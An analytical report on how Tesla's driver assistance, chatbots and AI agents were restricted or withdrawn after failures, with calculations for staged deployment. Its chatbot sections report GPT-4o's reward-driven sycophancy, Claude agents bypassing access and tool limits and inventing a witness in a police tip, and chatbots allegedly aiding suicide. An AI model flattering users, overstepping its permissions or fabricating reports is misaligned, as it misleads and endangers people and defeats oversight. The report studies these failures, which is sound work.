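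Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce punitive damages to about $129 million, based on Tesla's $43 million in compensation. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify any punishment.

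Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) object that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The objection has some basis, since several other carmakers also judged driver attention by steering force in 2017. But Cadillac had already developed a system that tracked the driver's head with a camera, and the NTSB had told Tesla about the weakness in Tesla's approach 19 months before the Key Largo crash. The appeal was still pending in summer 2026.

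California's DMV got Tesla to drop the name "Autopilot" from its marketing in the state by threatening to suspend the company's licences there, but drivers could keep using the system. Tesla had already added the word "Supervised" to the name Full Self-Driving.

### New investigations of Full Self-Driving

Federal regulators have since turned to Full Self-Driving, which also requires a supervising driver but attempts much more of the driving. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.88 million cars after reports that the system had driven through red lights and changed lanes into oncoming traffic. The 58 reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).

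In October 2024, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into poor visibility after four crashes, covering 2.4 million cars. By March 2026 it had reports of nine incidents, one of them fatal, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The agency then expanded the inquiry to 3.2 million cars and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which Sriram and Shepardson describe as a required step before the agency can seek a recall.

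NHTSA (2026) found that the software often failed to detect when glare or airborne dust impaired its cameras, or warned the driver only just before the crash. In the additional crashes NHTSA identified from Tesla's responses, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since updated the detection software, and NHTSA is examining how well the update works. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the agency also suspects Tesla has under-reported such crashes.

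People have continued to die in crashes in which Tesla's driver assistance was reportedly on. In June 2026, a Model 3 drove into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. By then, NHTSA had opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes involving driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). In November, Hill and Parkinson cited federal filings on three more fatal crashes in which Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was reportedly on.

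### Why drivers trusted Autopilot too much

A driver who distrusts Autopilot is likely to watch the road, which would have been enough to prevent many of the crashes NHTSA reviewed. The NTSB identified overreliance as a cause of the crashes in Williston, Mountain View and Delray Beach, where lower trust could have saved lives.

Autopilot's design encouraged drivers to trust it highly and did too little to limit that trust. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" because it combined weak driver monitoring with a system that took a large share of control. Autosteer switched off when a driver adjusted the steering by hand, which discouraged drivers from helping to steer. The competing systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed on their own. Competitors also generally used names with words such as "assist", whereas "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control.

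Even a driver who knows the system's limits may struggle to stay alert. The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation for long periods when they have little to do. Tesla warned drivers to hold the wheel, but doing so does not make monitoring the system less dull.

Experience with Autopilot usually reinforces inattention. Suppose inattention led to one fatal crash per 100 million miles on Autopilot. An owner who used it for 10,000 miles a year would have only a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of such a crash. Nearly every owner would see the system work and might check it less as a result, as the students did in Reichenbach and colleagues' spacecraft experiment. Owners who heard about a stranger's death would weigh it against hundreds of their own uneventful trips.

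Improving the software could therefore reduce errors but also lead drivers to miss a larger share of them, because rarer errors give drivers fewer reminders to watch. The car becomes safer only if the drop in errors outweighs the rise in the share that drivers miss.

### Why Autopilot stayed on sale

Having a human driver in the car made it easier to treat each crash as that person's failure. Drivers had accepted responsibility for supervising the car, and the NTSB listed what people had done first in its probable causes. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Uber's test car in Tempe also had an employee supervising it, and Arizona still suspended the company's testing.

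Uber differed from Tesla partly because Uber owned its test cars, so stopping them took nothing from the public. Withdrawing Autopilot would have taken a feature from about two million owners, many of whom used it without trouble. That would have been unpopular but technically easy, since Tesla could change the software remotely and already locked out individual drivers who ignored its warnings.

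The regulator's powers probably matter more. Unlike Cruise, Autopilot had no permit that a state could suspend, so NHTSA had to gather evidence of a defect while the cars stayed on the road. Cruise lost its permits in three weeks, while NHTSA's second Autopilot investigation took more than two years to produce a recall. The visibility inquiry took 17 months to reach the stage before a recall. Even a recall usually leads to a repair rather than a ban.

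The 13 fatal crashes in NHTSA's review were also spread over more than five and a half years, or about one every five months. No single crash forced a decision about the whole system the way the dragging did for Cruise. The drivers who died had chosen to use Autopilot, which may have limited public anger. Benavides and the woman in Katy had not, so crashes like theirs may put more pressure on Tesla.

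Owners' good experiences probably helped sustain demand, but how much is unclear from the available evidence. The evidence is clearer that low public trust did not stop sales, and that trust in driver assistance rose during the investigations.

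## Chatbots and AI agents withdrawn or restricted after a failure

Like Tesla, chatbot companies can change their products remotely, but they have often been much quicker to switch something off. The table gives the time from the release of the product or faulty update to its withdrawal, except for Tessa, where the time starts at the first widely shared complaint.

| Case | Trigger | Time to withdrawal | Removed | Returned |
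|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay, March 2016 | Racist and abusive posts on Twitter | About 16 hours | The whole chatbot | Nothing, apart from a brief accidental reappearance |
| Meta's Galactica, November 2022 | Fluent but false scientific text | Within 3 days | The public demo | Nothing |
| Tessa, May 2023 | Weight-loss advice to people with eating disorders | About a day | The whole chatbot | Nothing |
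| Google's Gemini, February 2024 | Historically absurd images of people | 3 weeks | Images of people | Images of people, after 6 months and with limits |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, April 2025 | Excessive flattery | 4 days | One update | The previous version, at once |
| xAI's Grok, July 2025 | Posts praising Hitler | About 16 hours | Text replies on X | Text replies, within days |
| xAI's Grok, January 2026 | Sexualized images of real people, including children | About 2 weeks | Some image editing on X | Other image tools stayed available to subscribers |

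Most of the failures in the table were not severe. For example, Gemini's images of Black and Asian soldiers in 1940s German uniforms put nobody in danger. Tessa is an exception, because eating disorders can kill, and so is Grok's production of sexual images of children. The table is therefore better evidence of how easily companies can withdraw a chatbot than of how they respond to a death.

Microsoft designed Tay to learn from the people who talked to it. The company apologized and said that a coordinated group of users had exploited a weakness it had overlooked. Galactica, which Meta trained on scientific papers, wrote convincing articles about things that did not exist. Meta closed the demo, but this mainly stopped casual use because researchers could still download the model.

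Tessa belonged to the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity that was closing its human helpline at the time. Researchers had built the chatbot to give scripted answers, but the company that hosted it later added generative AI. NEDA said it had not known about the change and that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa without a similar complaint. However, conversations with the scripted version are poor evidence about the version that gave the harmful advice.

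Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where that made no sense. xAI blamed Grok's posts of July 2025 on a change to the code behind its X account that made the chatbot echo users' extremist posts. Six days after xAI disabled the replies, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million. Officials had presumably negotiated the deal earlier, but they still went ahead after the failure.

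### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This was a case of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI's unusually detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), acknowledges that such behaviour could endanger people's mental health or encourage them to take risks.

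OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal favoured such answers.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

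OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and some of the experts who tried the new version before release said it "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. The results of OpenAI's standard behaviour tests looked good, but it had no release test for sycophancy, although its published specification for model behaviour discourages it.

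OpenAI had also given the update to a small share of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. Those users seemed to like the update, and OpenAI released it despite the experts' unease. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and how much people use the product, so a model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on them even if it earns those ratings by flattery. The experts' impressions were vague, but the experts were judging something other than whether users were pleased.

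OpenAI also designed the safety tests that could block a release mostly to find ways a malicious user could do harm, rather than to detect sycophancy, which can harm someone who only wants advice. OpenAI says it had not fully recognized how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal decisions.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and ended the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first and paying users got it later on April 29. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so the company had still exposed a very large number of people in a few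 days.

Restoring the old model did not fix the weakness in the release process that had let the faulty update through. OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It was adding sycophancy tests, and it planned to give more weight to experts' hands-on checks and to release some updates to volunteers first. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It now promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

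These are sensible changes, but most are hard for outsiders to check. The most important is OpenAI's promise to hold back an update that users like if experienced staff dislike it, and the public normally wouldn't find out if the company broke that promise. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, saw a more basic problem, telling Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

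### Claude's actions on real websites

Chatbots mostly produce words, but AI agents can also fill in forms, run commands and buy things. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several cases in which Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended. It had

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
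- submitted sensitive forms when it should not have;
- worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token; and
- used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. It did not name the organizations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so its assessment is harder to check.

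The Philadelphia police identified themselves as the recipient of a false homicide tip from an AI model. During an automated test on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a page about an unsolved murder on the police department's site and filled in the tip form. It claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, but the site had given no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

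The tip did little damage. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it. A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person. The police also objected on behalf of the victims' families.

Anthropic attributed most of the incidents to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. That explanation does not fit the Philadelphia tip very well. The test's instructions barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. The model invented a witness, which was dishonest, and the test's designers had left it free to send the result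 to a real organization. Training a model to respect restrictions would not necessarily prevent either problem.

The police learned of the tip on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported their criticism of the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it, which they called "unacceptable". Most of that time seems to have passed before Anthropic knew. The company discovered the incidents in late September, according to a White House statement in Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic's failure was mainly in monitoring, whereas Cruise's managers knew within hours that their car had dragged a woman and did not tell the regulators.

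Anthropic had already built a monitor after the summer's cybersecurity incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes it as a classifier that checks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Such a monitor would probably have missed the Philadelphia tip, because the test deliberately gave the model access to live websites.

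In response, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. It also changed its training and notified the agencies involved. Prokerala reported that the White House told AI companies to secure their systems.

The suspension covered every internal evaluation, not only the kind that had failed, but Anthropic did not withdraw any product. It had been selling Claude Haiku 4.5 for about a year, and customers could still let the model act on the web. This may be reasonable, because a customer usually chooses the task and has a reason to look at the result, whereas the test generated its own tasks on random pages. Still, a model that invents a witness in a test could do so for a customer too. Evaluations without the live internet will also reveal less about how agents behave on it.

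### Deaths and self-harm

The most serious allegations against chatbots concern deaths, and companies have been much slower to restrict their products in response to these than to other failures. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February. She alleged that one of the chatbots had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship, and that the company had failed to protect him when he wrote about suicide.

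Character.AI expressed condolences, added a pop-up message that directs users to a suicide helpline, and contested the suit. It argued, among other things, that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the case to continue. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle this suit and those of several other families, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death.

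The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods, offered to help write a note and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that Adam broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

OpenAI also acknowledged in general terms that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The 100 referrals are therefore less reassuring than they sound, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still say something dangerous later. Adam died two weeks before the update that made GPT-4o more flattering, so that update cannot have caused his death, and restoring the previous version did nothing about the behaviour his parents describe.

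Seven more suits over suicides and severe delusions followed in November 2025. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

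A state that accuses a company of misleading consumers may not have to prove that the product caused any particular death. The suits are similar in that respect to California's case over the name "Autopilot", which ended with a change to Tesla's marketing. The states could likewise get OpenAI to change its marketing without much effect on how ChatGPT behaves, unless a court or a settlement requires more.

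The companies have mainly restricted what minors can do. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped people under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, though they could still use other features, such as making videos. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and may receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI later began estimating users' ages to apply stricter settings to those who seemed to be minors.

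Such limits depend on knowing who is a minor. Teenagers can lie about their age or use an account without telling their parents, and software that estimates age will mistake some minors for adults and some adults for minors. The limits also do not protect adults, including some of the people in the November suits.

Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors 21 months after Sewell Setzer's death and 13 months after his mother sued. Tay's posts were public and nobody could dispute that Tay had written them, whereas Sewell's conversations were private and the company disputed that it was responsible for his death. These differences, rather than the severity of the alleged harm, explain why Microsoft acted faster.

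### Why withdrawals are often partial and brief

A company can restore an earlier version of its software within hours if it has a sound one. OpenAI had one, so ChatGPT stayed online. Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people only three weeks after launching it, and had no earlier version to restore. The feature took six months to return, first for some paying users and with a ban on realistic images of identifiable people. The ease of reversing software therefore explains why companies can act quickly better than it explains how long a feature stays unavailable.

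Companies can also remove one function and leave the rest. Google let Gemini keep generating other images, and xAI kept Grok's image tools while it disabled text replies. In February 2023 Microsoft limited conversations with its Bing chatbot to five exchanges after long ones had produced threats and declarations of love. Like shrinking a robotaxi's operational design domain, the limit kept the product away from the conditions in which it had failed. Microsoft began relaxing it within days.

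Restricting what a chatbot does is harder than keeping a robotaxi off freeways. A robotaxi can check its position against a map, but a chatbot company has to recognize a forbidden request however a user words it. In January 2026, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then said it had stopped its chatbot, Grok, from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. A few weeks later, Reuters reporters could still get sexualized images of real people from Grok.

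Chatbots need no operating permit in the United States, so a company can usually restore a feature without anyone's approval. Waymo has to convince the California DMV before it returns to the state's freeways, but OpenAI could make its decision alone. Governments can still block chatbots, as Indonesia and Malaysia did with Grok in January 2026 over the sexualized images. Both countries restored access within about three weeks, after receiving assurances from the company. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there for about a month in 2023. These interruptions were brief, which suggests that chatbots return quickly for reasons besides the lack of a permit requirement.

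The number of suicides among a chatbot's users cannot show whether the chatbot is dangerous unless its effect is large. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, who die by suicide at roughly the worldwide rate of 9 per 100,000 people a year. About 9,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it caused or prevented 90 deaths a year, the change would be no larger than the ordinary variation from year to year.

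Transcripts from a single death can show that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, which may be reason enough to restrict it, but not what the person would have done without it. People often turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them may have survived because of what ChatGPT told them, and lawsuits over deaths would not include their cases.

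A company can also blame the user, as OpenAI did when it cited its terms of use. Tesla could similarly blame the supervising driver. In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, mock jurors shifted some of an AI system's share of the fault to the victim or user, so this defence may have some success, though a real jury could react differently to the death of a 16-year-old.

### Products that never returned

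Tay, Galactica and Tessa are evidence against the idea that chatbots return because their makers can easily fix them or roll them back. NEDA did not restore the earlier, scripted version of Tessa, even though it had reduced participants' concerns about their weight in a randomized trial and could not have improvised the advice that caused the scandal.

These three products had little commercial value to their owners. Tay was an experiment, Galactica was a research demo, and Tessa was a free service from a charity already under attack for closing its helpline. Repairing them would have cost more money and risked more embarrassment for little gain. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok are their companies' main AI products, so the companies had strong reasons to restore what they had removed. Cruise's final closure also depended on whether its owner thought the business was worth the cost. Commercial value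 fits these outcomes better than the severity of the failures does, although seven well-known cases cannot prove that it explains them.

The faults also differed in how closely they were tied to the product's purpose. Tay was meant to learn from strangers on Twitter, so it was hard to protect it from malicious ones without giving up that purpose. Galactica was meant to write about science, but it could not reliably distinguish true statements from invented ones. Google, by contrast, could correct Gemini's images of people without changing the product's purpose.

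Even these disappearances were less complete than the table suggests, because the companies abandoned a name and an interface but kept developing the technology. Microsoft released a similar chatbot called Zo in December 2016, designed to avoid politics and religion. Meta released its Llama language models three months after it closed the Galactica demo.

Users sometimes resist a withdrawal. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people complained that they had lost a companion, and the company restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI had already described the dangers of the model's flattery, and the Raines sued the company later that month. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

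## What the evidence implies for staging deployment

OpenAI released the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users over two days, and took about two more days to conclude that something was wrong. Staged deployment could have reduced the number of people who used the faulty version. It releases a system to more people in steps, with conditions to meet before each step. It is meant both to find faults and to limit the harm they do before anyone finds them, and a method can do one of these well and the other poorly.

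### What each method reveals and how far it limits harm

Human supervision can reveal dangerous mistakes without anyone getting hurt, because a test driver can take over in time. If the driver catches 99% of them, the harm falls to a hundredth. This depends on the driver's attention, which failed in Uber's fatal crash in Tempe. A takeover also hides what the car would have done next. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo partly compensates for this by predicting crash rates from real collisions and near-collisions, combined with simulations of how events could have turned out.

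Testing in a limited operational design domain can reveal only the faults that arise there, so Waymo's city miles were weak evidence of how its cars would perform on freeways. Limiting the domain reduces harm by keeping the system out of conditions it may not handle, and low speeds also make crashes less severe. At 25 mph, Uber's top speed when it resumed testing, a car has about a seventh of the kinetic energy it has at 65 mph.

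Releasing a new version to a small share of users limits the harm a fault can do. If 1% of rides use the new version, a fault does about 1% of the daily damage it would do after a full release. A small release reveals common faults but can miss those that depend on scale. Ten robotaxis that stop at once may hold up only a few streets, but a whole fleet stopping can disrupt a city, as happened in Wuhan. Early users may also differ from later ones, so a chatbot that works well for adult volunteers may still fail a teenager in crisis.

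A small share of users can also be a lot of people. One percent of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 was 5 million. If each of them had ten conversations a week, a fault that occurred once in a million conversations would occur about 50 times a week.

Conditions for expanding a deployment, stopping it and returning it to service determine how long a fault can go on doing harm, though they don't reveal faults by themselves. A fault that injures one person a day will injure about 21 people if the company takes three weeks to stop, and one or two if a rule requires it to stop the next day.

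### How large a stage has to be

The Poisson formula gives the chance that a fault will appear at least once in a stage of a given size.

| Fault occurs once in | 1,000 rides | 10,000 rides | 30,000 rides | 1 million rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rides | 63% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 10,000 rides | 10% | 63% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 1 million rides | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 63% |

If a fault does not appear in 30,000 rides, the company can be 95% confident that it occurs less than once in 10,000 rides. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, so a fault that occurred once in 10,000 rides would happen about 50 times a week across its whole service.

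Fatal faults are much harder to find. A fault that kills someone every 100 million miles has about a 0.05% chance of causing a death in a 50,000-mile stage, the distance California requires a company to test without a driver before starting a commercial service. Even a fault that killed someone every million miles, which would make the cars about 90 times as deadly as human drivers, would have only a 5% chance of causing a death in that distance.

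Lengthening a stage does not solve this problem, because when a fault is this rare, the chance of seeing it is almost the same as the expected number of deaths during the stage. Any stage small enough to make a death unlikely is therefore too small to reveal the fault through deaths.

Frequent updates make rare fatal faults harder to detect. If Waymo replaced its software every two weeks, its entire fleet would drive about 8 million miles on each version, based on its mileage in early 2026. A fault that kills someone once every 100 million miles on average would have about an 8% chance of showing up before the next update.

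### Simulation, near misses and safety arguments

Developers therefore need evidence besides safe operation to be confident that fatal failures are rare enough, as *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) also argues. Simulation can provide some of that evidence, because engineers can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times without risk. By 2020, Waymo had driven billions of miles in simulation and about 20 million on public roads, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). Waymo also staged scenarios on closed courses and used these tests, along with road driving, to check that the simulator was realistic.

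A simulator can leave out situations that nobody has recorded or imagined. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes a company that simulates 10 billion miles using data from 100 million miles of real driving. Suppose there are 100 kinds of dangerous situation, each of which arises once in 100 million miles. The real driving would miss about 37 of them. One of those 37 would arise about every 2.7 million miles, or about six times a month for a fleet that drives as much as Waymo's. Simulating more miles from the same recordings would not necessarily add the missing situations.

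Near misses can reveal some of these faults before anyone dies. If a fault kills someone every 100 million miles and causes 1,000 near misses for every death, it will cause a near miss every 100,000 miles. A 300,000-mile stage then has a 95% chance of revealing it. Koopman and Wagner argue that developers must investigate near misses, as the aviation industry already does, instead of waiting for fatal crashes to accumulate.

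The ratio of 1,000 to 1 is only an illustration, and a company may not know the real ratio. Some faults may cause hardly any near misses. The fault that made a Cruise car drag a pedestrian took effect only after a collision, so a count of ordinary close calls would probably not have revealed it.

A safety case can cover failures too rare to observe. Waymo's cars, for example, have backup braking and steering. If the main brakes failed once in a million miles and the backup failed one time in 1,000 when needed, both would fail together about once in a billion miles. No affordable road test could show this rate directly, but separate tests of each part could support it, provided that no single fault disables both.

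Such arguments often go wrong on that proviso. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives two examples of carefully checked software that proved unreliable. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

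Regulators differ in how much they rely on design evidence. According to Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation regulators accept evidence of good engineering practice and do not require statistical proof that software is safe enough. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for good engineering and independent checks, including statistical testing. The nuclear regulator's approach suits robotaxis better, because they depend on machine learning, and the established ways of verifying software work less well on it.

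### How quickly a company can expand

Bishop and colleagues also calculate how much further operation a clean record can justify. They use conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method described earlier. The assessor starts with a probability that the system has no dangerous design faults. The table shows how much further the system can then operate with 95% confidence that it will have no mishap.

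| Initial confidence that the system has no dangerous faults | Further operation supported |
|---|---|
| 50% | A fifth of the operation so far |
| 82% | As much as the operation so far |
| 92% | Five times the operation so far |

The results depend heavily on the initial confidence, so a company that wants to grow quickly needs strong evidence from before the release. A larger fleet also reaches the permitted amount of operation sooner. In one example with 92% initial confidence, five vehicles work in a restricted place, such as a mine, for two years without a mishap. That record supports another ten years of operation with five vehicles, but only about ten months if the company starts adding ten vehicles a month. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the supported period above 15 months.

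Nobody can be very confident that the software in cars on public roads has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues instead suppose that the assessor of a small test fleet is 80% confident that the cars have at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. A company that accepts a 10% risk of a mishap in each period could then run one car for a month, three for the next month and nine for the month after. If it then stayed at nine cars, its record would support running them for about four more months.

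This calculation applies only while the software and driving conditions stay much the same. Moving to a new city can weaken the evidence, as can a software update, and Zhao and colleagues use the same formula for both. The company needs some clean miles in the new city too, unless it is certain that its cars are at least as safe there. Snow or unfamiliar road layouts would be good reasons to doubt that.

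### Rules for stopping and designs that make it easier

Before a stage begins, a company should decide what would make it stop, because stopping becomes harder once customers and revenue depend on the system. Favarò and colleagues report that Waymo sets its safety targets before each evaluation. A board of senior staff then approves the release, the maximum mileage, how to divide that mileage between cities and how gradually to update the fleet. Favarò and colleagues do not publish the targets, though, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding they are.

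A simple count can work as a stopping rule for minor but fairly common events. Suppose a company will tolerate one near miss per 100,000 miles, or an average of three over a planned 300,000-mile stage. A rule to stop at seven would halt a system at the tolerated rate about 3% of the time, and one at three times that rate about 79% of the time. A lower limit would catch more bad systems but also stop more good ones. If the company chose the limit after counting six near misses, it could easily persuade itself that six was acceptable.

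One severe failure may be enough to justify stopping a deployment, so counting failures is a poor rule for severe ones. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) proposes a readiness score for AI agents with "hard blocks". A critical safety failure or a breach of the limits on an agent's tools would prevent release, however high the agent's average score.

Waymo gives its reviewers more discretion. No criterion automatically outranks the others, though Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked a release or restricted a service already in operation. This discretion lets reviewers respond to failures that no rule covers, but it also lets them explain away an inconvenient result. OpenAI similarly released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease. Developers could automatically block release for a few of the most serious failures and leave the rest to reviewers' judgement.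 That would make the worst failures harder to explain away and still let reviewers respond to unexpected ones.

Stopping is also easier, and so more likely to happen early, if a company can switch off one function without the others. Waymo could keep its city service running when it stopped driving on freeways, which was much less disruptive than a full shutdown would have been. But functions that run separately may still share software, so the company has to check the others for the same fault before leaving them on.

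Releasing an update in stages lets a company find faults while most users still have the old version. If Waymo gave an update to 5% of its cars, those cars would complete 30,000 rides in a little over a week. A new fault that occurred once in 10,000 rides would appear about three times in that period, instead of about 60 times if every car had the update. Waymo could also compare the updated cars with those still running the old software.

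However, a slow release is not always safer. If the update corrects a dangerous fault, waiting leaves that fault in 95% of the cars. The company may then do better to restrict the affected function in every car while it tests the correction on a few.

### How AI companies stage their releases

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused general release of its new frontier (most capable) models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to use a model for harm. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei wrote that the filters were not good enough for more capable models. The company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

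Making release depend on the filters is sensible because a small public release is a poor test of them. Accidental faults appear roughly at random, but people who want to misuse a model look for weaknesses and can share what they find. A filter could work for a million ordinary users and still fail when a skilled attacker tries to get past it. Evidence about misuse therefore has to come mainly from experts who try to defeat the filter before release.

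Anthropic has also chosen users by how much it trusts them. In spring 2026 it declined to release a model called Mythos to the public, saying it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process in which developers can give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners (Internet Governance Project, 2026). Such a review can test for dangerous abilities, but it is less likely to reveal harm that develops over months of private conversations.

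Some of Anthropic's conditions apply before a model has any outside users. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Two weeks is enough time to find common problems, but not rare ones unless the company runs targeted tests.

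Competition makes such promises hard to keep. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that stops alone may lose customers to its rivals. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have asked the US government to help create a way to slow frontier development if necessary. A shared rule would give companies less commercial reason to ignore a stopping condition.

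### The cost of waiting

Delaying deployment can also lead to more deaths if a system is already safer than people. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a study in which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled 500 possible futures. In one, automated cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and improve to about 90% safer by 2035. These cars save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and the cars save 580,000 lives.

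In all 500 modeled futures, early release saved at least as many lives in the long run as later release. This is mainly because cars that go on sale sooner start preventing deaths sooner and, the model assumes, improve faster by driving more.

The argument is strong against waiting 20 years for near-perfection, but weaker against adding a few months to a stage. It also depends on the cars being safer when they go on sale, and Koopman and Wagner object that developers will not know this with much confidence. The United States had about 37,000 road deaths in 2016. If automated cars drove 1% of the miles and were 10% safer, they would prevent about 37 deaths a year. If they were twice as dangerous, they would add about 370. A 10% chance of the second outcome would be enough to cancel the expected benefit.

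Staging partly avoids the choice between releasing too early and waiting for proof. Koopman and Wagner would allow a first release on a reasonable expectation of safety if the company had sound engineering and a strong safety culture, and committed to learning from operation. This could put cars on the road sooner than requiring near-certainty would, while putting few people at risk.

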